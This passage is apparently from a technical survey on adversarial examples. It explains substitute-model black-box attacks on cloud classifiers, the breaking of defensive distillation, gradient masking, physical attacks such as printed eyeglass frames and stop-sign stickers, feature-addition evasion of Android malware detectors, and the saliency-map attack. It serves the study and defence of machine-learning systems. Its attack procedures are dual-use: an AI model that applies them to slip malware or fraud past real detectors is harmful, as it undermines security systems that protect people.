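3. Submit the inputs to the target and record its labels.
4. Train the substitute on these pairs.
5. From each input x, make a new one, x + λ · sgn(∂F_o/∂x), where F_o is the substitute's probability for the label o that the target gave x. This moves every pixel by λ, here 0.1, in the direction that raises F_o. Add the new inputs to the old ones and go back to step 3.
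6. After several rounds, make adversarial examples on the substitute and send them to the target.

The fifth step matters because an attacker cannot query all K^M possible images, where M is the number of pixels and K is the number of values each can take. Papernot and colleagues tried random noise as queries, but the substitutes learned nothing useful from it, probably because noise does not resemble the inputs the target was trained for. Their method concentrates the queries around realistic images, in directions where the substitute's output is changing. The set doubles in each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. To slow this growth, they augmented only a random selection of 400 inputs per round after the third, which reduced the total for ten rounds from 102,400 queries to 3,600.

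The researchers first attacked MetaMind, an online service that trained neural networks on its customers' data. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and 36 hours later received access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, but no information about its design. They started one substitute from 150 MNIST test images and another from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. The substitutes were only 81% and 67% accurate, but MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made on the first and 78.72% of those made on the second. The researchers made these examples with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by ε (here 0.3) in the direction that raises the loss.

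Services from Amazon and Google produced classifiers with about 92% accuracy on the same digits. The table gives the percentage of adversarial examples each classifier misclassified, again at ε = 0.3. Logistic regression is a simple model without hidden layers.

| Queries | Amazon, neural network substitute | Amazon, logistic regression substitute | Google, neural network substitute | Google, logistic regression substitute |
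|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44 | 96.19 | 84.50 | 88.94 |
| 2,000 (with random selection) | 95.68 | 95.83 | 91.57 | 97.72 |
| 6,400 | 96.78 | 96.43 | 97.17 | 92.05 |

Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was a logistic regression, which probably explains why a logistic regression substitute did so well after 800 queries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) bases the attack on transfer across learning techniques as well as within one, so the substitute and target can be different kinds of model. Only the substitute needs gradients, so the target can be a decision tree, which has none.

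These success rates depend heavily on the perturbation budget. An ε of 0.3 allows every pixel to change by nearly a third of the brightness range, which leaves a digit legible but plainly altered. Against a network the researchers had trained themselves, the rate was 85% at ε = 0.5 and only 22% at ε = 0.25. The attackers also had little control over which wrong label the network assigned. As ε grew, MetaMind's network labelled most of the altered digits as 4s or 8s. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, a 2020 survey, cites experiments by Liu and colleagues that found a similar limitation in large models. Untargeted examples transferred easily, but targeted ones rarely kept their target label. The difference does not matter for a malware filter, which has only two labels.

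### Defensive distillation

An attacker can know a network's weights without knowing how its owner has defended it. An attacker who had the weights of the bank's cheque reader but didn't know about the rounding step would waste effort on small changes that the rounding erases. Neither the 2015 chart nor Biggio and Roli's tuple lists knowledge of the defence separately, though both could include it in knowledge of the model. A defence from the same year showed why it should be listed separately.

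Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a method that Hinton and colleagues had devised for compressing large networks into small ones. The last layer of a classifier turns a list of scores z, called logits, into probabilities. With a setting T, called the temperature, the probability of label i is

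F_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_l e^(z_l/T).

A high temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the labels. The defender trains a network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it gives each training image. A 7 that looks somewhat like a 1 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". The defender then trains a second network of the same size at the same temperature, using these probabilities instead of the original labels, and sets the temperature back to 1 before putting the second network to use.

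This richer information was meant to produce a smoother function, so that a small change to the input would have less effect. In the reported results, the success rate of the saliency-map attack, a method from the 2015 paper on threat models, fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The gradients that the attack relied on shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

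In the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke the defense in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They slightly modified a standard attack, chiefly by scaling down the logits, and made the network classify 96.4% of MNIST digits as a chosen wrong digit by changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* explains the mechanism. A network that trains at T = 100 learns to make its logits about 100 times larger, to compensate for the division by T. When the defender resets T to 1, the large logits remain. If the highest logit of an ordinary network exceeds the next by 5, the second most likely class gets e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, times the probability of the most likely one. If the gap is 500, the ratio is about 10⁻²¹⁷, too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores zero. The gradient rounds to zero in the same way,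 and an attack that follows it cannot make progress. Dividing the logits by 100 restores the gradient without changing any label, because the order of the logits stays the same. The fast gradient sign method still failed after this correction, and the paper could not explain why.

The stronger attacks in that paper succeeded on every image they tried, in all three norms. Distillation raised the average L2 size of the changes they needed from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, but 0.60 spread evenly over a small colour image is only about 0.01 per value. Temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the size of change the new L2 attack needed, whereas in the original tests attack success had fallen from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

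An attacker could also defeat distillation without access to the defended network. The same paper made adversarial examples on an undefended network and required the target label's logit to exceed all others by a margin κ. Nearly all examples transferred between two undefended networks once κ reached about 20. Transfer to a distilled network was just as reliable once κ was raised to 40.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

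The black-box experiments of 2016 produced the same result, and in them an attacker with less information did better than one with more. The fast gradient sign method failed when Papernot and colleagues applied it directly to a distilled network, but when they applied it to a substitute trained on that network's outputs, the resulting examples transferred to the distilled network at every temperature they tried.

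Defensive distillation causes gradient masking, in which the defended model lacks useful gradients but still has adversarial examples. An attacker can find these examples using the gradients of a substitute model that has not been distilled. Some early adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples made against it, had the same flaw. After training at ε = 0.15, one network misclassified 10% of the examples made directly against it at ε = 0.3, but 39% of those made against a substitute.

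*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on the attacker being unable to use their gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, under the threat model stated in each defence's own paper. The six kept between 0 and 9% accuracy under attack. These figures are for each defence alone, although three of the six had been proposed for use with adversarial training.

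The attacks were adaptive, meaning that Athalye and colleagues designed them with knowledge of the defence. They needed a different technique for each way a defence disrupted the gradients.

Some defences put an operation without a useful gradient in front of the network. For example, the output of the bank's rounding is constant except for a jump at 0.5, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker runs the image through the rounding and the network as usual, but computes the gradient as if the rounding had left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to follow over many steps. It would help the attacker who may repaint 20 pixels choose which ones to repaint, but it would not help the attacker limited to changes of 0.1.

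Other defences transform the input at random before classifying it. This makes any single gradient unreliable, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Still others pass the input through a long optimisation loop, which makes gradients vanish or explode. The attacker avoids this problem by searching over a different set of variables.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a defence may be masking its gradients:

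- A one-step attack beats an attack that takes many steps, which suggests that the longer search is getting stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images. Any classifier should fail when the attacker can replace the whole image.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
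- A much larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Defensive distillation had shown the second sign in 2016. The two defences in the study that did not rely on spoiled gradients both used forms of adversarial training. The better known one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.031.

### Secrecy and the real attacker

Cryptographers have long followed Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The owner then has less to keep secret and can easily replace the key if it leaks. Evaluators who apply the principle to classifiers must assume that the attacker knows the defence. Athalye and colleagues therefore give their white-box attacker the network, the weights and the defence, and withhold only the outcome of random choices made while the system runs.

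A model's weights are a poor equivalent of a cryptographic key. An almost correct key to a good cipher reveals nothing, but an attacker can fool a model using only a rough substitute for it. One substitute model got a third of MNIST digits wrong, yet attackers used it to alter digits so that MetaMind's network misclassified 79% of them. Random choices made at run time are closer to a real key because nobody knows them in advance, but attackers have defeated randomised defences by averaging over those choices.

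The objection to this standard is that real attackers often know much less. Serban and colleagues point out that a threat model describes a hypothetical attacker, who may have little in common with a system's real attackers. They argue that the choice of threat model should depend on the application, including the effort an attack takes, the harm it does and whether the owner can recover. Someone with one forged cheque does not have the weights of the bank's model, and 800 strange cheques from one customer would attract attention. That protection is weaker online because several users could split the queries between them, as Papernot and colleagues noted in 2016.

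The objection is sound with respect to risk, and a bank may reasonably decide that its main concern is a black-box attacker. It should then state how many queries its robustness claim allows and whether the attacker sees probabilities. A white-box evaluation concerns whether adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget. If 45% of images have none, no attacker who keeps to the budget can fool the model on those images, whatever the attacker learns later. A claim that relies on the attacker's ignorance can stop being true once someone trains a good substitute model, even if the weights never leak.

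### Evaluation in 2026

Evaluators still rely mainly on gradient attacks. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) describes the usual practice as reporting a model's accuracy on unaltered inputs alongside its accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD searches much like the 2013 attack by Biggio and colleagues, but follows the gradient of the loss. Evaluators also commonly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of complementary attacks that Croce and Hein designed to need no tuning. When they tested published models with it, many that had seemed robust did considerably worse.

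Durgule tested whether the course of an attack reveals how robust a model is. He trained three small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, one with ordinary training and two with adversarial training at different budgets. He measured robust accuracy with 20-step attacks from three random starting points per image, and recorded the course of an attack from a single random starting point. The two adversarially trained models had substantially different robust accuracies, but their average loss curves and the steadiness of their gradients looked much alike. The number of steps before the first error separated the models better. The study covers one small type of network on an easy dataset, so it supports only the modest conclusion that gradients that behave well under attack do not show that a model is robust. Similarly, the warning signs of 2018 can reveal a bad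 evaluation, but their absence does not show that an evaluation is good.

The length of the search matters too. Durgule found that 20 steps were enough for the loss to level off on his models, while Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000, depending on the defence. Some defences also require changes to the standard attack. For example, PGD gets no usable gradient from the bank's rounding until someone replaces that step in the gradient calculation. The 2018 study covers nine papers from one conference, so it doesn't give a failure rate for defences of image classifiers published in 2025 and 2026. A high score under PGD or AutoAttack doesn't show whether such a defence would survive an attack designed for it.

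## What the attacker can change

Evaluators search a set of inputs for one that fools the model, and by choosing that set they decide what the attacker can do. A larger set or a better search can lower the measured accuracy.

Write A(x) for the set of inputs an attacker can reach from a starting input x. An attacker with a norm budget has

A(x) = {x′ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε}.

Other attackers have different kinds of sets, such as all the misspellings of an email that its recipient can still read. Robust accuracy depends on every input in A(x), so enlarging A(x) can lower robust accuracy but never raise it. A proof of robustness for one set also covers its subsets, but it doesn't cover inputs outside the set.

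The other part of an attacker's capability is the number of queries allowed, which affects whether the attacker finds the adversarial examples in A(x). This limit can be very strict in practice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues note in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a social media site might ban a user at the first attempt to upload a pornographic picture.

### Evasion and poisoning

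An evasion attack picks an input from A(x), while a poisoning attack changes the training data and so the model. The poisoning budget is a number or share of training examples. Poisoning can work without any change to the input, as when mislabelled cheques in the training data make the bank's network misread an unaltered 3.

The 2015 chart leaves out poisoning because Papernot and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input made after training has ended. The attacker goals in the chart also assume a fixed network, so they don't cover an attacker who changes the network by poisoning its training data. A threat model for that attacker has to include how much of the training data they control.

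### One image under three budgets

The bank's image of a 3 has 784 pixels. The table gives the largest change to it that each of three budgets permits, measured in each of the three norms.

| Budget | Largest L0 | Largest L2 | Largest L∞ | Example of a permitted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 ≤ 20 | 20 | 4.47 | 1 | 20 pixels go from black to white |
| L2 ≤ 2 | 784 | 2 | 1 | 4 pixels go from black to white, or all 784 change by 0.07 |
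| L∞ ≤ 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 | all 784 pixels change by 0.1 |

None of these sets contains another, so robustness under one budget doesn't guarantee robustness under the other two.

With the L0 budget, the attacker can repaint up to 20 of the 784 pixels. The changes look like scattered specks, or like a short pen stroke if the pixels touch, and strokes in the right places could turn the 3 into a real 8. There are more than 10³⁹ ways to choose 20 pixels, too many to try, so the attacker needs a rule for picking promising sets.

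The L∞ budget limits the change to each pixel separately, so changing one pixel doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the others. Changing every pixel by the full amount leaves a faint grain over the image. Brightness must stay between 0 and 1, so black pixels can only get brighter and white pixels can only get darker.

Under the L2 budget, the squares of the changes to all the pixels may add up to at most 4. Changing one pixel by 1 therefore uses as much of the budget as changing 100 pixels by 0.1. The attacker can make a few large changes that look like specks or many small ones that look like grain, or concentrate the change where the network is most sensitive.

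Training against one kind of change may give little protection against the others. Madry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against L∞ changes of up to 0.3, and by mid-2018 nobody had broken it within that limit despite many attempts. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Sharma and Chen had already fooled it with changes that were small by other measures.

### Programs that must still run

A norm ball poorly describes the changes an attacker can make to malware, because a small change to a program can stop it from working. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) builds an attack around the need to keep the program working. The paper uses DREBIN, a collection of 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious Android apps. It represents each app as a list of 545,333 zeros and ones, each recording whether the app has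 a certain feature, such as permission to use the camera. The average app has 48 of these features.

An app either has a feature or lacks it, so the smallest possible change to an entry is 1. An L∞ budget below 1 would forbid every change, and a budget of 1 would allow them all. Grosse and colleagues instead counted the changed features and set a limit of 20. They allowed only additions, because removing a feature might break the app. They also allowed only features that come from the manifest, a file in which an app declares its components and permissions. Adding one takes a single extra line and leaves the program code alone. If I is the set of features that the attacker can safely add, the reachable set is

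The attacker can change up to 20 entries of the binary vector x from 0 to 1, choosing only entries whose indices are in I. All other entries must stay the same. The set of allowed inputs is therefore A(x) = {x′ ∈ {0, 1}ⁿ : x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every i, x′ᵢ = xᵢ for i outside I, Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ) ≤ 20}.

In this attack, the attacker knows the network's weights. At each step, the attacker calculates which absent feature would most raise the probability of "harmless", adds it, and recalculates. The attack ends when the label changes or the additions run out.

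Grosse and colleagues tried this attack on networks of many sizes. It got between 35% and 84% of previously detected malware past them, and between 60% and 80% for most networks. The average number of added features ranged from about 10 to 18. When they retrained the detector on manifest features alone, the success rate rose as high as 99%, probably because the detector no longer used any features the attacker was not allowed to change.

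Defences that work on images may also do worse on malware. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) compared twelve attacks and four defences on two malware datasets. Every defence except adversarial training was less effective than on images.

Gilmer and colleagues consider even the additions-only set unrealistic for malware, because malware authors have no reason to start from a random existing sample and change only a few of its features. They can write new code, and some already encrypt the harmful part and vary the decryption routine from copy to copy. A norm ball around a malware sample therefore includes broken programs but omits rewritten ones. The results of Grosse and colleagues are still informative, because a detector that fails against an attacker who can only add lines to a manifest will also fail against one who has more options.

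### Paper, glasses and stickers

Attackers in the physical world can change an object or its surroundings, but they can't set the values of individual pixels. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether adversarial perturbations still work after being photographed. They altered ImageNet photographs to fool Inception v3, a network whose weights they had, and printed them on an office printer. They then photographed the prints with a phone, without carefully controlling the light or angle, and gave the network the cropped photographs.

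The table shows the percentage of altered images that the network still classified correctly when the L∞ budget was 16 out of 255 brightness levels. Each experiment used 102 images. For the last column, Kurakin and colleagues kept only images that, in digital form, the network had classified correctly before the change and misclassified with at least 80% confidence afterwards.

| Attack | Digital file | Photograph of print | Photograph, selected images |
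|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (one step) | 36.3 | 36.4 | 5.1 |
| Many small steps, any wrong label | 28.4 | 49.0 | 60.0 |
| Many small steps, towards the least likely label | 1.0 | 60.0 | 87.5 |

Without any perturbation, accuracy on photographs of randomly chosen images was between 71% and 80%. The attack that worked best on the digital files was the least effective after the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that attacks with many steps find finely adjusted perturbations, which are easily destroyed by printing and photography. Selecting images beforehand greatly helped the one-step attacker but hurt the others, perhaps because the most confident digital errors depended on the finest adjustments. An attacker who can choose the starting image may therefore be much stronger than one who cannot.

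Kurakin and colleagues did not adapt their images for printing, so a more specialised attack could do better. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed a similar procedure at budgets of 2 to 16 brightness levels. In those tests, printing destroyed ordinary perturbations, including those from the one-step method. Attacks that accounted for printing and photography reduced accuracy to zero in many cases.

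In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) let the attacker change a few pixels by a large amount. They printed patterned eyeglass frames, which three of the researchers wore in front of face-recognition networks. They had trained one network to recognise 10 people and another to recognise 143, and both were about 97% accurate on ordinary photographs. Wearers who were only trying to avoid being recognised as themselves succeeded at least 80% of the time. Impersonating a randomly chosen person was less reliable. Two wearers succeeded in about 88% of attempts, but the third, who tried to pass as the actor Clive Owen, succeeded in only 16%.

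These frames are easy to see, but Sharif and colleagues wanted them to be inconspicuous, so that a bystander who noticed the glasses wouldn't suspect an attack. The wearer could also plausibly blame a failed match on the software. A norm can't express this requirement, because whether a patterned frame arouses suspicion depends on what people usually wear.

Road signs add a further difficulty, since the same alteration has to work as a car approaches. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed stickers for a stop sign by minimising

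λ‖M·δ‖ + P(δ) + average over i of loss(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), t).

Here t is the label the attacker wants, and the xᵢ are images of the sign from various distances and angles, some with artificial changes in brightness and position. The mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, which keeps the perturbation off the background. Tᵢ turns and scales the stickers to match the sign in image i. P is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce, and λ sets how much weight is given to keeping the changes small. Averaging over the images steers the optimiser towards one set of stickers that works from many viewpoints.

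Eykholt and colleagues trained two classifiers, with accuracies of 91% and 95.7%, and attacked each with full knowledge of its weights. They photographed the altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. Black and white stickers caused the first network to classify the sign as "speed limit 45" in all 15 photographs, and graffiti-shaped stickers did so in 10. In video from a car travelling at up to 20 miles per hour, the black and white stickers caused the same error in 84.8% of the sampled frames. The second network classified the sign as "speed limit 80" in 12 of the 15 photographs and in 87.5% of frames.

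These tests gave the attacker some help. Eykholt and colleagues cropped each photograph by hand so that the sign filled the image as the attack required. When they cropped roughly at random, the first network made the intended error in 70% of cases and the second in 60%, although both made some error in at least 90%. A car must also find the sign before classifying it. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites tests by Lu and colleagues in which these stickers did not fool object detectors, which locate and label objects in a whole scene. Eykholt and colleagues report that an improved version of their attack did fool one such detector, YOLO.

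### Five action spaces

By 2018, well over fifty papers on defences had used roughly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image from the dataset and may change it to any point within a norm ball around it. Gilmer and colleagues objected that papers often cited security to justify these rules without describing an attacker who would follow them. They proposed five "action spaces", which differ in whether the attacker chooses the starting input and in what the result has to look like.

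| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that no person can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | Walking past guards and face-recognition cameras in disguise |
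| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or function | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The usual rules come closest to the first of these, in which the attacker's change must be undetectable. Gilmer and colleagues could find no compelling example of this case in any real product or service. Many attackers benefit from subtle changes, but few need undetectable ones. Viewers of a pirated boxing match will put up with a cropped picture, so a pirate whose invisible change fails can try a visible one.

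Gilmer and colleagues also examined the examples that other papers had used as motivation. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which works in any light and from any angle. Designers of self-driving cars must already plan for missing signs. An attacker who must get past a guard as well as a camera would prefer a good disguise to patterned glasses. If a bank's cheque reader reads a larger amount than the cheque shows, a clerk who looks at the image will see the mistake and reverse the payment, so traditional forgery may be more attractive. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise finds it unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed vision systems.

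A common reply is that a norm ball is a minimal test, because a model that fails after a change nobody can see will also fail against an attacker who has more freedom. This holds whenever the attacker can make every change in the ball, for example when a pirate can edit every pixel of a video. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both the 2018 critique and the 2014 paper that introduced the fast gradient sign method, added dissenting remarks to the critique. He argued that security depends less on how many errors a model makes than on whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. Small perturbations can produce such errors. The critique also explains that the 2014 paper intended norm balls as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that solutions would carry over to harder problems.

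A network trained to resist small perturbations can still fail when the attacker makes other kinds of changes. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST network of Madry and colleagues by letting the attacker change anything except each digit and its immediate surroundings. Every digit remained legible, but the network's robust accuracy was 0%. In another test, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle. This attack required no knowledge of the network, and the median number of attempts before an error was six. Raising ε, the limit on perturbation size, enough to include the altered backgrounds wouldn't have solved the problem, because images of other digits would also have fallen within the limit.

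Some attackers can't make every change in the norm ball. Someone with a few stickers can't spread a tiny change over the whole scene, and a malware author can't use changes that break the program. A model might fail the norm-ball test and still resist both attackers. The test therefore seems a sensible requirement where attackers control the digital image, but passing it is weak evidence of security.

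Passing can also cost ordinary accuracy, which helps an attacker who makes no perturbation at all and simply submits inputs until the model gets one wrong. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by l and raises accuracy on attacked inputs by g. If all errors are equally costly, the defence is worthwhile only when the share of inputs that come from attackers exceeds

l / (l + g).

A defence that loses 6 percentage points of accuracy on clean inputs and gains 48 on adversarial ones would raise overall accuracy if attackers sent more than one input in nine. In a comparison by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, the threshold for one defended model was 7.1%. The calculation assumes that attackers use only the kind of attack tested.

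A more realistic test needs a way to check whether a change has preserved an image's content, and no known function does this reliably. Gilmer and colleagues suggest collecting several families of harmless transformations, training a model on some families and testing it on the rest. Allowed changes are even harder to define for language models, because changing one word can reverse a text's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. And when a user writes the whole prompt, there is no original to compare it with.

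### Evidence on real attackers

The real attacks that Gilmer and colleagues describe involve large, obvious changes and required no knowledge of machine learning. Video pirates crop the picture or film a television screen, and spammers compose images from scratch. People also enjoyed fooling Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. The things that fooled it included a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, a granola bar and a traffic cone.

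In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) conclude that actual attackers use simple tactics. Their group included researchers at universities, Meta and the security company Norton, and their evidence included submissions to a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the group could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to craft a real-world attack.

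More recent papers repeat this conclusion without adding new incidents. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to systems that detect network intrusions. Attackers don't have the gradients of such a system, and its owners don't design it to answer outsiders' queries. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them independently. According to the paper, changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical.

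An attacker without gradients can still search systematically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges that real attackers may use fuzzing, which means trying many variations of a file and keeping those that work. The paper assumes that such an attacker would proceed much as in a gradient attack but choose candidate changes at random. The search might take longer, but it could find the same adversarial examples. Attackers can also get around the lack of gradients by using a substitute model.

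The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that gradient attacks are rare. A company that discovers a malicious file may be unable to tell how the attacker chose the changes, and successful attackers have little reason to publish their methods. The evidence for simple tactics is stronger because people have observed them directly. This also gives defenders a reason to start with simple tactics. Gilmer and colleagues argue that a filter needs to withstand random noise added to the background of a picture before anyone can expect it to withstand a gradient attack that is allowed the same changes.

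## A worked attack from 2015

In 2015, Papernot and colleagues proposed a rule for choosing which pixels to change when an attacker may change only a fixed number. Their attacker knows the network's weights, aims at source/target misclassification of a given digit and tries to change as few pixels as possible. They presented the attack, known in later papers as the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), at an IEEE security conference in Saarbrücken in March 2016.

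### A network with two inputs

Papernot and colleagues introduce the method on a network small enough to plot. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and applies the sigmoid function φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

h₁ = φ(w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂), h₂ = φ(w₂₁x₁ + w₂₂x₂), F = φ(w₃₁h₁ + w₃₂h₂).

They trained this network on 1,000 examples of the logical function AND, which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. For fractional inputs, they defined the right answer as the AND of the inputs rounded to the nearest whole number.

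At (1, 0.37) the network outputs 0.11, which rounds to the correct answer, 0. At (1, 0.43) it outputs 0.95, which rounds to 1, although the correct answer is still 0 because 0.43 rounds to 0. Changing one input by 0.06 (Papernot and colleagues give the step as 0.05) is therefore enough to make the network err.

An attacker can find such places from the derivative of the output with respect to an input. By the chain rule,

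∂F/∂x₂ = F(1 − F) · [w₃₁h₁(1 − h₁)w₁₂ + w₃₂h₂(1 − h₂)w₂₂],

and anyone with the weights can calculate every term. The factor F(1 − F) is largest, at 0.25, where the output is 0.5, and almost zero where the output is close to 0 or 1. The derivative is therefore large only in a narrow band where the network switches from one answer to the other. Between the two points above, the output rises on average 14 times as fast as the input. Near (1, 0) the derivative is small, and an attacker starting there would have to move x₂ by about 0.4.

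The example explains the method well but is weak evidence about trained networks. The network was trained only on the four cases with whole-number inputs, and switching at 0.4 fits those as well as switching at 0.5. The training data did not reflect the rounding rule that makes 0.43 an error.

### From derivatives to a choice of pixels

Papernot and colleagues define the forward derivative as the Jacobian of the classifier's function F, the matrix of partial derivatives ∂F_j/∂x_i. Each entry gives the rate at which the output for label j changes as pixel i gets brighter. For an MNIST digit, the matrix has 784 × 10 = 7,840 entries. The derivative is called "forward" because it is calculated from the input layer forwards. Earlier attacks on deep networks used the gradient of a loss, which combines the effects on all the labels into one number per pixel. The Jacobian keeps these effects separate,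 so the attacker can look for pixels that raise the output for the target label and lower the outputs for the others.

The adversarial saliency map scores each pixel i by how well it does both. For a target label t,

S(x, t)[i] = 0 if ∂F_t/∂x_i < 0 or Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂x_i > 0,

S(x, t)[i] = (∂F_t/∂x_i) · |Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂x_i| otherwise.

A pixel scores zero if brightening it would lower the target's output or raise the total of the other nine. If F holds probabilities, the second test is redundant. Probabilities add up to 1, so any increase in the target's output lowers the total of the others by the same amount, and the score of a pixel that passes is the square of ∂F_t/∂x_i. Papernot and colleagues used the logits instead, because the final conversion to probabilities produced extreme derivatives that made the map less accurate. Logits have no fixed sum, so all ten can rise together and both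 tests are needed.

Very few single pixels pass both. The attack therefore scores pairs, adding up the derivatives of the two pixels before applying the tests. Papernot and colleagues give this example:

| Brightened | Effect on target | Total effect on other labels | Passes? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel p | 5 | 0.1 | no | 0 |
| Pixel q | −0.5 | −6 | no | 0 |
| Both | 4.5 | −5.9 | yes | 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55 |

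Pixel p raises the target strongly but fails because it also raises the others very slightly. Pixel q lowers the others strongly but also lowers the target a little. Together, they raise the target and lower the others.

The complete attack on a digit then runs as follows.

1. Compute the derivatives of the ten logits with respect to every pixel of the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels still available and pick the best.
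3. Set both pixels to full brightness and remove them from the search.
4. Stop if the network now gives the target label, if the attack has reached its limit on changed pixels, or if no pixels remain. Otherwise go back to step 1.

This is a greedy search. It takes the best pair at each step and never undoes a choice, even if later changes make an early one unnecessary.

### Results on handwritten digits

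Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits. This version had 99.41% accuracy on the MNIST test set. They took 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets and tried to turn every image into each of the nine other digits, which makes 270,000 attempts. Each attempt could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, which at two pixels per step allows 56 steps, or 112 pixels.

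The attack succeeded in 97.10% of attempts and took less than a second per image. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 of the 784. The success rate was between 97.05% and 97.19% on all three sets, so the network was no safer on the images it had trained on.

When the attack darkened pixels instead, the success rate over 9,000 attempts fell to 64.7%. Papernot and colleagues suggest that erasing parts of a digit removes information the network needs to classify it. The rate may also have fallen because most of an MNIST image is already black, which leaves the attacker fewer pixels to darken. The successful attempts changed slightly fewer pixels on average (3.62%), but this average excludes the many failed attempts.

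The researchers also started from a completely black image and brightened pixels until the network classified it as each digit in turn. They could clearly recognise the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5, and took this as a sign that the saliency map finds pixels relevant to each digit. Carlini and Wagner repeated this test with stronger attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, and none of the results were recognisable. The network evidently did not need a recognisable digit to make these classifications, even though the weaker attack sometimes produced one.

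### Hard and easy pairs of digits

Some changes of label were much harder than others. Images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy to turn into something else, while 0, 2 and 8 were hard. As targets, 0, 8 and 9 were easy, and 1 and 7 were very hard. This is perhaps because the attack can only add brightness. A few extra strokes can make a 1 look something like an 8, but adding strokes can't remove the loops of an 8.

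To compare pairs of digits, Papernot and colleagues defined the hardness of reaching target t from source s as

H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ,

where τ is the success rate and ε the average share of pixels changed at that rate. They estimated it by running the attack with nine different limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels, and adding up the areas between neighbouring results. Suppose that three limits gave success rates of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, with average changes of 1%, 2% and 4%. The hardness would be 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.5.

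The hardness measure covers only the success rates that the attack reaches, so it can underrate the most difficult changes of label. If the attack almost never achieved a certain change, the range of success rates would be short and the measured hardness low, even though the change was nearly impossible. This probably had little effect on the LeNet results, because nearly all attempts succeeded, but it matters more for robust networks.

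Papernot and colleagues also tracked the label probabilities during the attack. The number of changes needed to move an image off its original label varied a great deal between pairs of digits, but the number then needed to reach the target label was about the same across pairs. This fits their observation that the network classified some digits more confidently than others.

### What people saw

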